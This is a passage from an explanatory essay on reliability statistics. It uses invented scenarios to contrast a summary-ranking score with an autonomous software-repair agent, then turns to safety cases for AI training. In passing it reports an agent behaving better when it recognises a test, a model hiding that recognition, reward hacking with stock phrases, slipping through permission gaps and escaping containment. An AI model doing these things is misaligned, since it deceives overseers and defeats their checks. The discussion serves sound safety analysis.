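The office and the developer must now each decide whether to rely on the quality score. The office wants to use it to choose the best of four draft summaries, which an analyst then reads. The developer wants to train an agent on it and sell the agent to customers, who will use it to repair software on live files without anyone reviewing its work. This is a new use, because the developer's scope statement allowed only training on copied files. All the costs, volumes and test results for the two uses are invented for illustration.

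### How the cost of failure sets the standard

A simple formula gives the average loss to expect from a use:

expected loss = number of uses × failure rate × cost per failure.

The office summarises 5,000 reports a year. A failure is a chosen summary that contains a fabricated finding. Each failure wastes an analyst's afternoon, which costs $300, and one in 50 gets into a published report, which costs another $20,000 to correct. The average cost of a failure is so $300 + $20,000/50, or $700. Choosing better drafts saves analysts ten minutes a report, which is worth $10 a report, or $50,000 a year. The office breaks even if 1.4% of the chosen summaries fail, or about one in 70.

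The agent will make a million repairs a year at a profit of $20 each. Its worst failure is to delete a customer's only copy of its records, which would cost $2 million. The developer breaks even at one deletion in 100,000 repairs. This standard is about 1,400 times as strict as the office's.

Even the break-even rate is too lax, because at that rate ten customers a year permanently lose their records. Profit on other repairs doesn't help them, and some may go out of business. Irreversible losses therefore need a separate limit. Suppose the developer and its customers agree to accept at most a 10% chance of any such loss in a year. At one deletion per million repairs, the chance is 63%. Keeping it to 10% requires a rate of about one in 9.5 million.

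This calculation treats deletions as independent, but every customer uses the same agent. An update to a popular program could trigger the same mistake at hundreds of companies on one day.

### The rule of three

Suppose experts check 500 of the summaries that the score picked, and none contains a fabricated finding. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 500 clean results is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%, so a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. In general, *n* independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

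This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

The office can accept a rate of 0.6%, which would mean 30 bad summaries a year and a loss of $21,000, well below the benefit. If the agent made 500 repairs without deleting anything, the same bound would still allow up to 6,000 deletions a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million repairs without a deletion, and meeting the limit on irreversible losses takes about 28 million.

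The bound is more cautious than a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds in decisions to be conservative may backfire. If the office starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 2). Here that is 0.2%, which gives an expected loss of $7,000. The paper recommends using whatever real information is available before the test, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations.

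*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that caution also builds up when people combine several bounds. Suppose a repair has five steps, and 500 separate trials of each step show no failures. The 95% upper bound on each step's failure rate is about 0.6%, and adding the five bounds gives 3%. But if each step really failed 0.6% of the time, the chance of 2,500 clean trials would be about one in three million. The 95% bound on the sum of the five rates is only about 0.6%.

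### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained agents. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

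Fixing faults as they are found doesn't solve this. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that is slow in use but quick to test. If a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could be tested to their standard in 16 days. The developer could also test the agent quickly, by running thousands of simulated repairs at once and detecting missing files automatically, but the trials would be expensive. At $2 each, three million trials would cost $6 million, and the 28 million would cost $56 million, nearly three times the year's profit. Butler and Finelli add that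 testers must also establish whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Subtle security flaws in the repaired software would be harder to detect than missing files.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what we can infer from a period without failures. If software has run for *t* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one.

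Other evidence can help, but less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and we start with no opinion of the method and treat each product as an independent trial, the next product has an 11/12 chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining such a record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically.

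They accept that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only because a great many switches had been in service. The developer could gather the same kind of evidence only by putting its customers' files at risk.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 partly reflects the argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

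### When optimisation changes the cases

The rule of three applies only if the test cases arise in the same way as the cases in use. Littlewood and Strigini attach the same condition to their predictions, and note that a program's reliability can vary greatly between sites. Optimisation violates the condition even when the site stays the same, because it changes which outputs people get.

If the office's experts had checked 500 random drafts instead of 500 winners, the bound for the winners would be 2.4%, which is above the break-even rate, because best-of-4 can make a draft up to four times as likely as before. Checking the winners avoids this. The experts would still have a 13% chance of missing the earlier rare flaw, but it affects only 0.4% of best-of-4 winners, a rate the office can tolerate.

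Training has no such built-in limit on how much more common a behaviour can become. The agent's training run included 320,000 attempts, but the agent changed after every 16 of them. The version produced by the last update made none of those attempts, so they are not a large test of it.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so testers have to run the repaired program for a long time before they can trust it. The developer likewise has to stop training and test the final version on new tasks. Even then, customers' systems may differ from the test environment, or the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave better.

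### Two verdicts

Suppose both teams have carried out the checks described so far, including the developer's stress tests, with these results:

| | Choosing one of four summaries for an analyst | Training an agent that acts without review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Experts found no fabricated findings in 500 winning summaries. Their marks kept rising up to best-of-100. | The score agrees with experts on ordinary work. The final version made 500 new repairs without deleting anything. |
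| Remaining doubt | Up to 0.6% of chosen summaries, or 30 a year, may contain a fabricated finding. | The test allows up to 6,000 deletions a year. Two known flaws in the score remain open, and customers' systems may differ from the test environment. |
| Worst loss | A published report repeats a fabricated finding and costs $20,000 to correct. | Customers lose their records permanently, at $2 million each, possibly many at once. |
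| Verdict | Use the score until the approval expires. | Don't release the agent. Continue training only in isolation. |

The office would reach the opposite verdict if nobody read the summaries. Suppose it fed them straight into a program that approves payments, and a fabricated finding cost $50,000 on average. Even at the best guess of a 0.2% failure rate, ten failures a year would cost $500,000, ten times the benefit.

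The developer could reverse its verdict by having the agent propose repairs instead of making them. The agent would work on an isolated copy, and the customer's staff would keep the original files, read the changes and decide whether to apply them. A deletion would then cost perhaps $500 to fix. At the 0.6% bound, deletions would cost $3 million a year and the reviewers' time another $10 million, against $20 million in profit.

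Keeping the originals is essential. If the agent made 6,000 destructive changes a year and reviewers missed one in 20, 300 deletions would still get through. But keeping the originals won't undo every kind of harm. If a repair contains a security flaw that exposes private data, restoring the old files doesn't make the data private again, so customers with sensitive data might reasonably refuse even this version.

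### Making a case without relying on the score

If the developer still wants the agent to act alone, it needs an argument that doesn't depend on the agent always behaving well. Other industries use a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) adds that the claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. "The agent is safe" is too vague for a critic to challenge, so the developer could instead claim that "no customer permanently loses a file because of the agent".

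Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

The agent might have three layers of protection. It attempts a harmful deletion in at most one repair in 1,000, the file permissions let through at most one attempt in 10,000, and restoring from backup fails at most once in 100 times. If these failures are independent, a customer permanently loses a file at most once in a billion repairs. Showing that directly would take three billion repairs without a permanent loss, while testing the layers separately takes about 3,000, 30,000 and 300 trials.

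The weak point is the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. In the developer's case, one stolen password might open both the files and the backups. Training makes this worse, because an agent could learn to get through a gap in the permissions every time, even if only one in 10,000 accidental attempts would. A backup on a machine that the agent has no connection to is a better barrier, because it depends much less on predicting what the agent will try.

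In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a similar approach for training frontier models, the most capable ones. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

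The proposal combines training for good behaviour with containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use versions of the model in training to attack their own test environments, store records of its actions where nobody can alter them, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects danger. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers could each veto a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so following them could support the developer's decision to train the agent in isolation but not a decision to release it.

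By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also said it relies heavily on containment during training because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm.

### Whether safety cases rest on proxies too

Critics can object that a safety case only moves the problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that cases for the systems of that time could use tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Those tests are proxies too, and a model might do badly on one because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. OpenAI's guidelines also call for tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and for thresholds that would block a run. A developer could lower the measured rate by making the model better at hiding this recognition.

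A later OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI capability has the same difficulty. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

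The safety case can itself become a target. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants the managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also to want a case that passes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's list of practices but doesn't think completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

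Defenders can reply that nobody can avoid proxies, and that a safety case at least states which claim depends on which measure. It can also combine measures that fail in different ways. For example, a stock phrase that wrongly raises the reward model's score won't change a count of the customer's files before and after a repair. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true, so expert judgement will probably remain part of such cases.

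Outside assessors can make that judgement more independent. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will examine claims about, for example, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are well chosen but says their access falls short of what OpenAI had promised.

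The reply is convincing for a harm the developer can define and physically prevent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. It is much weaker for harms nobody has listed, or for a system that might escape its containment. In those cases the argument again depends on measuring how the system will behave.

### Asking too much of a harmless use

Holding the office to the agent's standard would be the opposite mistake. To show that fewer than one chosen summary in a million contains a fabricated finding, experts would have to check three million summaries, or 600 years' worth of reports. At $30 each, the checks would cost $90 million to protect a benefit of $50,000 a year.

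The office should also compare using the score with what it would do without it. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the overall risk, partly by operating where surgeons can't. Without the score, the office's analysts would read a draft chosen at random. That draft might also contain a fabricated finding, and the analysts would lose the ten minutes that a better draft saves them.
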